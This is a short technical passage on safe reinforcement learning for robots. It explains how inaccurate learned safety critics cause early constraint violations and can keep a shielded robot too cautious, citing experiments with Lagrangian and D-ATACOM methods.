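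Methods that learn their safe set depend on a critic that is least accurate early in training, and rare events make it less accurate still. In experiments by Ascari and colleagues on the smaller map, violations were 20% of the Lagrangian method's total when the critic learned alongside the policy, and 1% when it had learned in advance. D-ATACOM starts by moving without constraints to gather data, which Magliano and colleagues identify as a source of early violations. When they removed this period and fixed the safety threshold on a simple air-hockey task, violations fell and learning was faster.

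Training also corrects some of the critic's errors more readily than others. If the critic rates a dangerous action as safe, the robot takes it and the resulting accident provides the missing data. But the robot never takes a useful action that the critic wrongly rates as dangerous, so it collects no evidence to change the estimate. A shielded robot can therefore remain too cautious for the rest of training, unless the critic generalizes from similar actions or the designer sometimes lets the robot try a rejected action under supervision.
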